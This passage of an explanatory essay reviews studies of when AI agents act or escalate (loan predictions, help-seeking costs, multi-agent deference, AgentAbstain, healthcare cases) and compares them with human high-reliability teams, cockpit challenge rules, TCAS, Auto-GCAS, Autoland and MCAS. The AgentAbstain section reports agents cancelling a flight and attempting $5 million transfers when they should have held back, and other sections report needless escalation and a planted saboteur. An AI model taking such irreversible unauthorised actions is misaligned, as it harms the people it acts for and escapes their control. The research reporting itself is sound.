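An agent can also escalate decisions it should make itself. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either act on them or escalate to a human. If escalating costs *c* and a wrong action costs *w*, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below

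1 − *c*/*w*

If a mistake costs four times as much as escalating, the threshold is 75 per cent.

The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was for each kind of case, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. Model size did not predict this threshold. It was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano and above 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. On the fitted trend, Llama would escalate most decisions even at 100 per cent accuracy.

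Without this information, the models overestimated their accuracy in about two-thirds of the combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80 per cent was close to its actual accuracy of 78, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on some decisions about abusive comments. An employer would need to test such a model on the specific work it would do.

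Telling the models that an error costs four times as much as escalating improved their choices, especially if they could also reason for longer:

| Correct choices to act or escalate | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to weigh errors against escalations. It made almost no mistakes afterwards, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training. But it still needed to be given an estimate of its accuracy. Without one, it made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and got only 48 to 68 per cent of choices right when an error counted as four times as bad as escalating.

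Some models ask for help even when doing so is certain to lower their score. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families on multiple-choice questions worth 1 point each. The models could answer themselves or lose points to consult an expert. At the largest deduction for waiting, 1.5 points, a correct answer from the expert scored at most −0.5, while a wrong answer of their own scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 21 to 94 per cent of trials.

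These models ran with their reasoning mode off, and most were small. The mistake is common, but not every model makes it. In a wider test of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, 28 clearly asked more than 5 per cent of the time at the same cost, and 16 more than half the time.

These results differ from the roughly rational choices in the contract experiment. One possible reason is that a model deciding whether to consult an expert must compare two sources of answers, not just judge itself. The seven models asked more often when they were less confident. But when help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent changed how often they asked by less than 6 percentage points, when it should have increased it by 42 to 72. Adding that the expert would reply after zero seconds made five of the seven ask more often.

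In a study by You and colleagues, a simple rule outside the model chose between the stored answers of each model and the expert. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A rule based only on each model's average accuracy did about as well as one that used its confidence on each question. The accuracy-based rule needs a reliable measure of past accuracy, but it doesn't require the agent to judge itself.

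Training also reduced the average loss from bad choices by 59 to 87 per cent. However, the trained models were more likely to make different choices in situations where asking had the same expected value, so behaviour can become less predictable even when average loss falls.

### Deferring to the best member of a group

In a team of several agents, an agent also has to recognise when another member knows more. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models discuss for four rounds, then took a majority vote. Some teams, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, ranked items by their usefulness for surviving a shipwreck or a crash on the moon, and one member had the expert's ranking information.

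Even when everyone knew who the expert was, the teams' errors were 59 per cent larger than the expert's own on the shipwreck task and 82 per cent larger on the moon task. Telling the teams who the expert was made almost no difference on either task, so identifying the expert was not their main difficulty. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heater would be of little use on the sunlit side of the moon, and another member proposed moving it to eighth place as a compromise.

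On the moon task and a third task about choosing a student president, teams did better when non-experts deferred to the expert and worse when they looked for a compromise. The gap between team and expert also grew with team size. However, compromise meant that a member told to sabotage the ranking did little damage. A team that always followed whoever claimed expertise would be easier to mislead.

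Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on difficult exam questions. These teams scored 6 to 41 per cent below what they could have scored by always following a member who had the right answer. That standard is hard to meet because the right member changes from question to question and may have guessed. When the researchers named the most expert member for each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The evidence that models ignore known experts is therefore much stronger for the older, smaller models.

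### Irreversible actions and rare cases

Mistakes about when to hand back a decision matter most when the agent can't undo its action. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

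Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of the 17 models, at 59.5 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 53.4. On average, models handled 81 per cent of the tasks where they should act but only 59 per cent of those where they should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. Whether a model succeeded at a task did not predict whether it would hold back on the altered version of that task.

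The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. Seven cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. When a problem emerged during the work, 74 per cent of the failures happened after the agent had received the information that should have made it stop.

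*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), which used 400 simulated healthcare cases, also found that conflicting information caused errors. Open-weight models that did well on straightforward cases often failed to escalate altered ones. Some answered despite a contradiction, and others hedged instead of escalating. Instructions to consider uncertainty sometimes made the models perform worse.

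The share of cases that call for a handback is far higher in these benchmarks than in most jobs. Half of the tasks in *AgentAbstain* call for one, and every task in HiL-Bench has gaps. If an agent hands back 90 per cent of the cases it should and 10 per cent of the rest, 90 per cent of its handbacks are justified in a test with equal numbers of each. If only one case in 1,000 calls for a handback, the same agent will make 9 justified handbacks and 999 needless ones in 10,000 cases. A supervisor who receives 111 needless handbacks for each justified one may stop reading them carefully.

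A test of a few hundred tasks is also too small to measure how an agent handles a problem that occurs once in 10,000 cases. An average score gives a mistaken $5 million transfer the same weight as a badly written report. Test designers can add dangerous cases, but they have to think of them first and know the right response.

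## Field studies of human teams that pass decisions to the most expert member

Some human teams have to be ready every day for the rare, dangerous events that benchmarks measure poorly. In the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying three organisations that seemed to do this well: the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and a nuclear power plant. The sociologist Charles Perrow had recently argued that serious accidents are inevitable in such complex systems. The Berkeley group wanted to know why these "high reliability organisations" had so few. Part of their answer was that people below the highest rank sometimes make the decisions.

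### Stopping flights on an aircraft carrier

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two aircraft carriers, under four captains, through training and deployment. They found that flight operations ran as if the ships had few ranks, although they had expected formal orders and salutes. Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing and negotiating, and a superior settled the plan by direct order only in the rare case of a deadlock.

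Events on the flight deck can move too fast for anyone to consult a superior. Even the lowest-ranking sailor there has the right and the duty to halt flights immediately if he sees a danger. Officers may criticise his judgement later, but they don't punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right. His authority is limited to stopping flights, which he can do without knowing how to run the deck. Others decide when flights resume.

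Roberts, Stout and Halpern (1994), in *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, also found that men at the lowest levels of two nuclear-powered carriers could make important decisions, and that the crews often changed how they made decisions. Looking back in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts writes that decisions follow rank in routine work but move to people with the relevant expertise in emergencies and very busy periods. Managers then watch and step in only if something is about to go wrong.

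The crews could work this way partly because they trained constantly and checked each other's work. Before each landing, sailors set four engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed, so that the cables on deck would stop it safely. As many as a dozen people might listen as others repeated the settings. By 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Nearly all of a carrier's crew changed every 40 months, so almost everyone was teaching or learning a job. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks, Rochlin and colleagues saw visibly higher risks to its crew and equipment.

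These studies are better evidence of how carriers work than of why they are safe. Roberts acknowledges that most research of this kind starts by choosing organisations that already seem reliable, so the researchers would not have seen whether unreliable organisations also let decisions move to experts. Some of the practices they did see may have served no purpose. Roberts retells an apocryphal story about an artillery crew in which one man always stood to the side with his fist clenched. A veteran of the First World War explained that the man was holding the horses, which the crew no longer used.

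### Deference to expertise and the Cerro Grande fire

In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) list "deference to expertise", their name for expertise-based authority, as one of five principles of high reliability organisations. They warn against confusing expertise with experience, since someone can repeat the same experience for years and learn little.

Their main example is a fire that a crew lit in New Mexico in May 2000 to clear dead wood. By 3 a.m. the fire was more active than expected and only six people were left to contain it, so Mike Powell, who was in charge, asked for 20 fresh firefighters. The dispatcher said the request would have to wait for his supervisor, who came in at seven. The new crew arrived at eleven, and two hours later the fire escaped. After two days, strong winds drove it towards Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes.

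Judging with hindsight, Weick and Sutcliffe blame the dispatcher for deferring to his supervisor instead of to Powell, who could see the fire. But investigators disagreed about how urgently Powell had asked, and the fire might have done far less damage without the wind.

The same fire also suggests how deference can go too far. Paul Gleason, a firefighter famous in his field, took charge on the first morning. Weick and Sutcliffe raise what they call the remote possibility that others then paid less attention because they assumed Gleason would notice anything wrong. His expertise also had limited effect because many of his good decisions were never carried out.

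The agencies had a rule for matching authority to expertise. Powell was qualified to lead simple burns but not highly complex ones, and he had to rate this burn's complexity beforehand. He correctly applied the rating scale he found online, but someone had posted the wrong scale by mistake, so he rated the burn as low to moderate in complexity. With the right scale, the rating would have been moderate to high. An expertise rule can therefore put the wrong person in charge when people judge that person's ability correctly but misjudge the task.

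### How trauma surgeons lend and recall leadership

In a trauma unit, the person with the highest rank is usually also the most expert. In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied a busy American unit where teams stabilise patients after car crashes, shootings and falls. Each team has three possible leaders, in descending order of rank: an attending surgeon, a fellow, and a resident who is still in training. Only one leads at a time, and that person is often not the most senior in the room.

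In one case, the attending surgeon arrived a few minutes after the patient, sat about eight feet from the bed and made notes while the fellow led. When the patient moaned in pain, the surgeon went to the bedside, questioned the fellow, ordered tests and procedures, and then sat down again. Leadership passed from the fellow to the surgeon and back within minutes, and nobody had to discuss whether the surgeon was entitled to take over.

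Klein and colleagues identified several influences on these moves:

- **The patient's condition.** Seniors took over when a case was urgent or unfamiliar and stepped back when it was routine.
- **Confidence in the junior.** Seniors left more to fellows and residents whose work they trusted.
- **Confidence in themselves.** They also left more to juniors if they felt able to repair any mistake.
- **Personal style.** Some seniors simply liked to be in control more than others did.

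The risk of leaving a resident in charge depends on how many of the resident's mistakes the surgeon can correct, as well as on the resident's competence. As a made-up example, suppose a resident makes a serious error in 10 per cent of cases. If the surgeon stands nearby and can correct nine errors out of ten, one patient in 100 is harmed. If the surgeon is treating someone else and can correct only half, five in 100 are harmed.

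Nurses made it easier for senior doctors to step back. They ranked below the residents but often knew more, and they would tell a resident to stop or fetch the attending surgeon. Written routines for the first minutes of treatment also helped, because everyone knew roughly what should happen next.

In an emergency, authority moved up to the surgeon, whereas on a carrier's flight deck it could move down to a sailor. Both moves gave the decision to someone with the knowledge it required, because surgical skill grows with seniority, while seeing a loose cable depends on where someone is standing. The surgeons also let residents lead to train them, rather than to get the best decision, and took over when the likely mistakes became too serious.

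The researchers spent more than 250 hours watching the treatment of about 175 patients, usually from about ten feet away, and interviewed 33 staff. In the second round of interviews, they described their tentative conclusions and asked whether these were right. About 40 per cent of those interviewed agreed entirely and the rest suggested changes, but this method may encourage people to agree. The researchers looked for what the teams had in common and did not compare patients' outcomes under different styles of leadership. They explain how surgeons passed leadership around, but their claim that this made treatment more reliable is an interpretation.

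The pattern has some support outside hospitals. Klein and colleagues cite Carrie Leana's 1987 study of an insurance company, in which supervisors delegated less when a decision was important and more when they trusted the employee and objective measures showed that the employee was competent.

### When a junior pilot takes the controls

A surgeon can take leadership back at will, but a junior who sees a senior making a mistake has no right to take over. Airlines address this through crew resource management. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in guidance reproduced by SKYbrary, defines this as the effective use of all available people, equipment and information. The people include cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and air traffic controllers as well as pilots. Much of the training teaches them how to raise a problem and how to respond when someone else does.

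A 1996 crash in Houston shows why pilots need protection when they question a colleague. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer of a Continental Airlines DC-9 asked to break off the landing, the captain refused, and the first officer did not challenge the decision. American accident investigators then recommended that airlines promise pilots they would suffer no consequences for doing so appropriately.

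Some airlines go further and tell the junior pilot when to take control. *Recommendation 15-10* (2015), which an industry committee submitted to the FAA, includes an example of such a rule. With some details filled in, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The aircraft is above its proper path to the runway. The pilot who is monitoring calls out "one dot high", referring to the scale on an instrument.
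2. The pilot who is flying should answer "correcting" and bring the aircraft back to the path. If so, the exchange ends there.
3. If there is no answer and no correction, the monitoring pilot challenges again, more firmly.
4. If the second challenge also fails, the monitoring pilot announces "I have control, going around", takes the controls and climbs away for another attempt.
5. The first pilot lets go, so that both know who is flying.

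The monitoring pilot can take over after two failed challenges, without being the better pilot or believing they are. The takeover also leads to a standard manoeuvre that gives the crew more time, so the pilot who takes over doesn't have to complete a landing that has already gone wrong.

The exact wording of the trigger matters. *Order in the Cockpit* (Pope, 1988) reproduces United Airlines' version, under which a pilot should suspect "subtle incapacitation" (looking normal but thinking poorly) if a colleague fails to respond appropriately to two spoken messages. One failure is enough if the aircraft has strayed significantly from its normal path or procedure. A rule based only on silence would not have applied in Houston, because the captain did answer. The 2015 recommendation also suggests a takeover if two challenges produce no correction, which covers a captain who replies but keeps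 making the same mistake.

A broader trigger creates more opportunities for conflict. Pope describes a captain who regains his senses just as the first officer grabs the controls, and who doesn't remember the two challenges. Both may then try to fly. If the captain is healthy and merely stubborn, an argument can turn into a physical struggle. Some flight managers therefore changed the rule so that the first officer must only "be prepared" to take command. This reduces the risk of a fight, but the first officer must again decide whether to take over, which is the hardest judgement and one the first officer is less comfortable making than anyone else.

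Even a clear rule depends on someone noticing the problem and being willing to act. When United had captains feign subtle incapacitation during simulated landings, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other pilots were reluctant to take over, and crews needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. In an informal poll by OPSGROUP, an association for people in flight operations, the most common explanation for why pilots did not take control was that the second pilot had also lost track of the situation, followed by difficulty in questioning a captain.

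Practice seems to help pilots take over when a colleague is incapacitated. The *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* describes a British airline's study of more than 1,300 simulated incapacitations during routine pilot checks, and states that training can virtually eliminate the risk from a physically incapacitated pilot when another pilot is on board. Taking over from a captain who is alert but wrong is harder, because that captain can argue back.

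### Challenges in hospitals

According to the medical blog KevinMD (2013), courses for anaesthetists teach a rule borrowed from US Army aviation, under which one crew member automatically takes over the duties of another who has failed to respond to two challenges in a row.

TeamSTEPPS, an American training programme for hospital teams, teaches staff a set of increasingly forceful phrases. If a nurse sees a doctor about to give a drug the patient is allergic to, the nurse begins with "I'm concerned" and gives the reason. If the doctor continues, the nurse says "I'm uncomfortable", and then "This is a safety issue", which colleagues have learned to treat as a signal to stop. Because the phrases are fixed, the nurse doesn't have to work out how bluntly to speak to a superior.

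If the doctor still carries on, TeamSTEPPS tells staff to take stronger action or go to a supervisor. A co-pilot can usually fly the aircraft, but a nurse can't finish an operation, so hospital staff often escalate instead of taking over. This works only if someone more senior can arrive in time.

### Calling a team when vital signs cross a limit

Hospitals can also decide in advance when staff should escalate. Many have a rapid response team, usually from intensive care, which ward staff can call without first asking the patient's own doctor. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) reports the largest early test, the MERIT trial. Staff were to call the team if, for example, a patient's pulse fell below 40 or rose above 140 beats a minute, or if they were seriously worried for any other reason.

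The trial randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team and the other 11 to carry on as before. After four months of preparation, the researchers compared the two groups for six months.

| Per 1,000 admissions | With the new team | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care | 5.31 | 5.86 |

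Calls to the rapid response team almost tripled, but the difference in harmful events could easily have been chance (p = 0.64). Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly, staff had called the team for only 30 per cent. At that rate, a team that could prevent a third of the events it was called to in time would prevent only 10 per cent of all events. Event rates varied so much between hospitals that the trial was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. The trial is therefore weak evidence against rapid response teams, but good evidence that introducing a trigger doesn't ensure that people use it.

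*Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015) gave a more favourable result. It combined 29 studies and found that rapid response teams were associated with 13 per cent fewer hospital deaths among adults and 35 per cent fewer cardiac arrests. Most of the studies compared hospitals before and after they introduced a team, so other improvements in care could explain part of the difference. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell over time across the two groups combined. A Cochrane review by McGaughey, Fergusson and colleagues (2021), which included four randomised trials, concluded with low certainty that rapid response systems may make little or no difference to deaths.

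*What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (2012), by Shearer, Marshall and colleagues, examined an Australian hospital network with an established rapid response system, in which staff must call a team from outside the ward when a patient meets set criteria. About 42 per cent of the unstable patients did not get the required response, although in most cases staff had recognised that the patient met the criteria and were worried. In interviews, staff gave mainly social and cultural reasons for not calling. The criteria had removed the need to judge whether the patient was ill enough, but a nurse still had to decide whether to bypass the ward's own doctors and call the team.

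### Rank as the power to lend authority

None of these organisations abolished rank. On the carriers, Rochlin and colleagues found that formal hierarchy helped the informal arrangements run smoothly. In the trauma unit, a surgeon could overrule a fellow and a fellow could overrule a resident, but never the reverse. Senior staff there used their rank largely to delegate authority and take it back. Even a co-pilot who takes over from a captain is using authority granted in advance by the airline, which outranks them both.

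Senior people usually compared abilities before delegating a decision to a junior. When a junior acted against a senior, the rule relied on something easier to observe, such as a hazard on deck, a second unanswered challenge or a pulse above 140. If juniors had to prove greater competence first, they would have to argue their case during an emergency, with the senior as judge. Some arrangements are looser. Bigley and Roberts (2001), cited by Klein and colleagues, found that authority among firefighters could move to people with better knowledge than those above them, though still within an extensive formal structure of roles.

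For Dana's warehouse, this supports giving a robot wide authority to stop traffic when there is a clear sign of danger, such as a reading above 80 degrees, and letting people decide how much control over routing to lend it.

### What an AI teammate may lack

Human teams can lend authority quickly because they know a lot about the people who receive it. An attending surgeon was once a resident, so the surgeon knows which mistakes residents tend to make and how to repair them. A person supervising an AI agent has no such experience to draw on, and may be unable to repair the agent's errors at all if it works faster than the person can follow. In the trauma unit, a surgeon who couldn't repair a resident's errors would have reason to delegate less.

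Shared training also lets people trust a role without knowing the person in it. Members of a trauma team may never have met, but each can assume that a fellow has finished several years of residency. They can't infer comparable preparation from an agent's job title. An agent's track record may also become a poor guide to its abilities when its developer updates the model, whereas a surgeon's skills are much the same after a week's holiday.

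Silence is also weaker evidence of trouble when the challenge comes from a robot. Two pilots sit side by side with the same instruments, so a captain who ignores two challenges is probably in trouble. Dana might not answer two messages from a robot because she is on the phone, and the robot could send both within a second. A challenge rule for software would therefore need a minimum interval between messages and a way to check that the person had received them.

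Aircraft carriers rely on checks by people in different places, such as the separate teams that set the engines for the landing cables. Several copies of one AI model would be a weaker safeguard, because a situation that misleads one copy may mislead them all.

Unlike a nervous first officer, an agent has no career to protect, so its designers may be able to make it issue the second challenge every time, though the person who hears it must still be willing to listen.

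## Aircraft systems that take control or return it: accident and incident records

For decades, aircraft have carried automated systems that contradict or override their crews. Flight recorders often show what the system did and how the pilots responded, with timing accurate to about a second, so accident reports are among the most detailed records of conflicts over authority between people and machines.

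### Überlingen: the controller or the machine

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. If a collision still looks likely, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as an order to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves.

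The official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gives the following sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb just as the crew starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
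| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent, and the crew obeys |
| 13 | | The crew reports the descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the first order to climb when it came. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot questioned the descent but had no official role on this flight, while the captain was the airline's chief pilot. Crew resource management is meant to help in such situations, but none of this crew had practised it in simulated flights.

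TCAS had better information than the controller, who was running two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his on-screen conflict warning and his main telephone lines. A German radar controller saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone. He didn't know that TCAS had ordered the Tupolev to climb. He also told its crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

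The rules didn't make clear whom the crew should obey. BFU found that the Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, yet also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, let pilots use their best judgement. ICAO (2002) pointed out that it had already told pilots, in its 1997 training guidance, to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instructions. BFU considered this guidance partly inconsistent with ICAO's other documents. DW reported that Russian officials expected pilots to weigh both sources and decide for themselves, while European officials insisted that TCAS had priority.

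Letting each crew decide is dangerous, even if both crews are excellent, because each advisory depends on the other crew not making the same maneuver. The Tupolev's crew did not take into account that the other aircraft had probably received the opposite order. TCAS can reverse its orders if a crew disobeys, but at the time it could do so only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending together, so TCAS did not reverse its orders.

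In a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, a controller's instruction had also conflicted with an advisory, and a crew had manoeuvred against the advisory. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the two cases led ICAO to strengthen its rules. Under the procedures that followed, pilots must obey an advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may decline to follow an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about stalling, wind shear or the ground take precedence over it.

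TCAS therefore briefly has authority over the aircraft's vertical path, although the pilots still operate the controls. Because of the rule, they don't have to compare the competence of TCAS and the air traffic controller during an emergency.

### How often pilots follow the advisory

Many pilots still don't fly the manoeuvre correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories in European radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's summary of the research, classified 38 per cent of advisories as followed and 58 per cent as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an IFATCA appeal to pilots and controllers, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34 per cent.

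These figures probably overstate disobedience, because the simpler of the study's two methods checks the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS orders a descent. The pilot takes the standard five seconds to react, then pushes the nose down at the standard rate, reducing the climb rate by about 480 feet per minute each second. After eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing slightly, even though the pilot responded correctly.

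Pilots did much better after 12 seconds but were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30 per cent, however long the orders lasted. The study didn't examine why, so it doesn't distinguish pilots who rejected an advisory from those who responded slowly or flew it badly. Airbus offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow advisories, which could reduce slow or inaccurate responses.

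### A takeover at the last moment

Fighter aircraft have a system that takes over the controls instead of giving orders. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* counts 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which US Air Force pilots flew working F-16s into the ground, causing 24 deaths. Some pilots had lost consciousness in tight turns, while others were disoriented or concentrating on a target.

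The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a digital terrain map. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it scans the ground around the aircraft's present and projected position and starts a recovery "at the last instant". According to Air Combat Command, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the system returns control to the pilot.

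To find the last moment, such a system has to calculate how much height a recovery would use. For an aircraft diving at speed *v* and angle γ over flat ground, a simplified version is

height needed = *v* × sin γ × *t* + *v*² × (1 − cos γ) / (4*g*) + safety margin

The first term is the height lost during the *t* seconds it takes to roll upright, and the second is the height lost while pulling out. The second term contains 4*g* because gravity cancels about one of the five *g*.

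Suppose an aircraft is diving at 250 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees and needs one second to roll upright. It loses 125 metres of altitude in the roll and about 215 in the pull-out. With a 50-metre margin, the system has to act at about 390 metres above the ground, three seconds before impact. If it acted two seconds earlier, at 640 metres, it could interrupt pilots who were diving deliberately and about to pull out.

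The system's three design requirements, in order of priority, are:

1. Do no harm. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains that the system must not make the aircraft lose control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or its pilot.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

It makes sense to put preventing collisions last, because a system that often interrupted normal flying would give pilots a reason to switch it off. Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* notes that fighter pilots were among those who opposed it at first. During tests in 1997 and 1998, engineers flew more than 556 manoeuvres, some of them dives at mountainsides. *NASA Pioneers Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports that they also looked for cases in which the system might interfere with the pilot. The pilot can cancel a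 recovery with a switch on the control stick.

Because the system waits until the last moment, it also doesn't have to estimate how good the pilot is. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by three seconds before impact, despite a warning, is very unlikely to have a better plan. But acting so late leaves little room for errors in the map or in the estimate of the aircraft's position.

In 2016, Auto-GCAS saved an F-16 pilot who had lost consciousness. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes this as the system's fourth confirmed save since the Air Force introduced it in late 2014. By July 2018, more than five F-16 pilots had credited the system with saving their lives, according to *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (Kamlet, 2018). A save is particularly clear when the pilot was unconscious, because otherwise someone has to judge whether the pilot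 would have pulled up in time.

### Autoland and two conscious pilots

Garmin's Autoland is designed to land a small aircraft when its pilot can't. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it starts by itself in some situations. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency as of October 2026.

That activation happened on 20 December 2025, when a King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, both pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged when the cabin pressure fell below a safe level. It chose an airport near Denver, landed there and shut down the engines. On the way it broadcast "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were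 conscious.

The pilots had legal authority over the aircraft and could have cancelled Autoland at any time. The operator said the pilots left it on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains, didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure, and had to keep either all of the system's functions or none. They monitored its performance and were prepared to take over.

Autoland had correctly detected the loss of pressure but had no reliable information about the pilots. Its broadcasts misled people on the ground, and the crew had trouble correcting the misunderstanding. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes a recording in which a pilot said the crew could communicate only on the emergency frequency. They would have had to cancel Autoland to change frequency. The airport's controller treated the aircraft as having no working radio.

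The pilots also used Autoland in a situation for which regulators had not approved it. Its flight manual restricts it to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The Air Current reports that Garmin could certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than airliner landing systems because, without it, nobody would be able to fly the aircraft.

Suppose such a system crashes once in 100 landings. Using it is much safer if the aircraft would otherwise almost certainly crash. But if a healthy crew would crash only once in 1,000 landings, giving control to the system makes a crash ten times as likely. If ice and an unexplained fault raise the crew's risk to one in 50, leaving the system on is safer. The King Air's pilots had to make this comparison without reliable figures for either risk.

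The pilots also had little guidance on how to supervise Autoland. The flight manual doesn't mention, for example, that the system can't break off a landing and try again. The Air Current expects that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had failed, whether or not they had the information they needed. This fits Elish's concern about people who are held responsible for automation they can't fully control.

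A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* argues that a conscious crew could have turned towards lower ground and descended sooner, whereas Autoland stayed at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while crossing mountains without cabin pressure. The safe landing doesn't show whether that would have been better, and a single success is little evidence of reliability. Garmin's test flights are stronger evidence, but they didn't focus on how conscious pilots would work with the system.

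### The 737 MAX: one faulty sensor

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle appeared too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

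On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS, the system that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

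The captain had authority over the aircraft, but MCAS kept taking back control of the stabiliser. When a pilot used the trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A pilot could hold the aircraft steady by reversing the full movement every time, but if the pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees of a 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would end each cycle one degree further towards a dive. The robot operators in Chiou's study experienced a similar conflict for control, with much less at stake.

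Pilots could stop MCAS completely by switching off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. But taking back control was harder because the pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS and the false reading set off other warnings at the same time.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, but knowing about it wasn't enough to save Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Another sensor failed, and the crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand at high speed. After power to the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

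Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It can now act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

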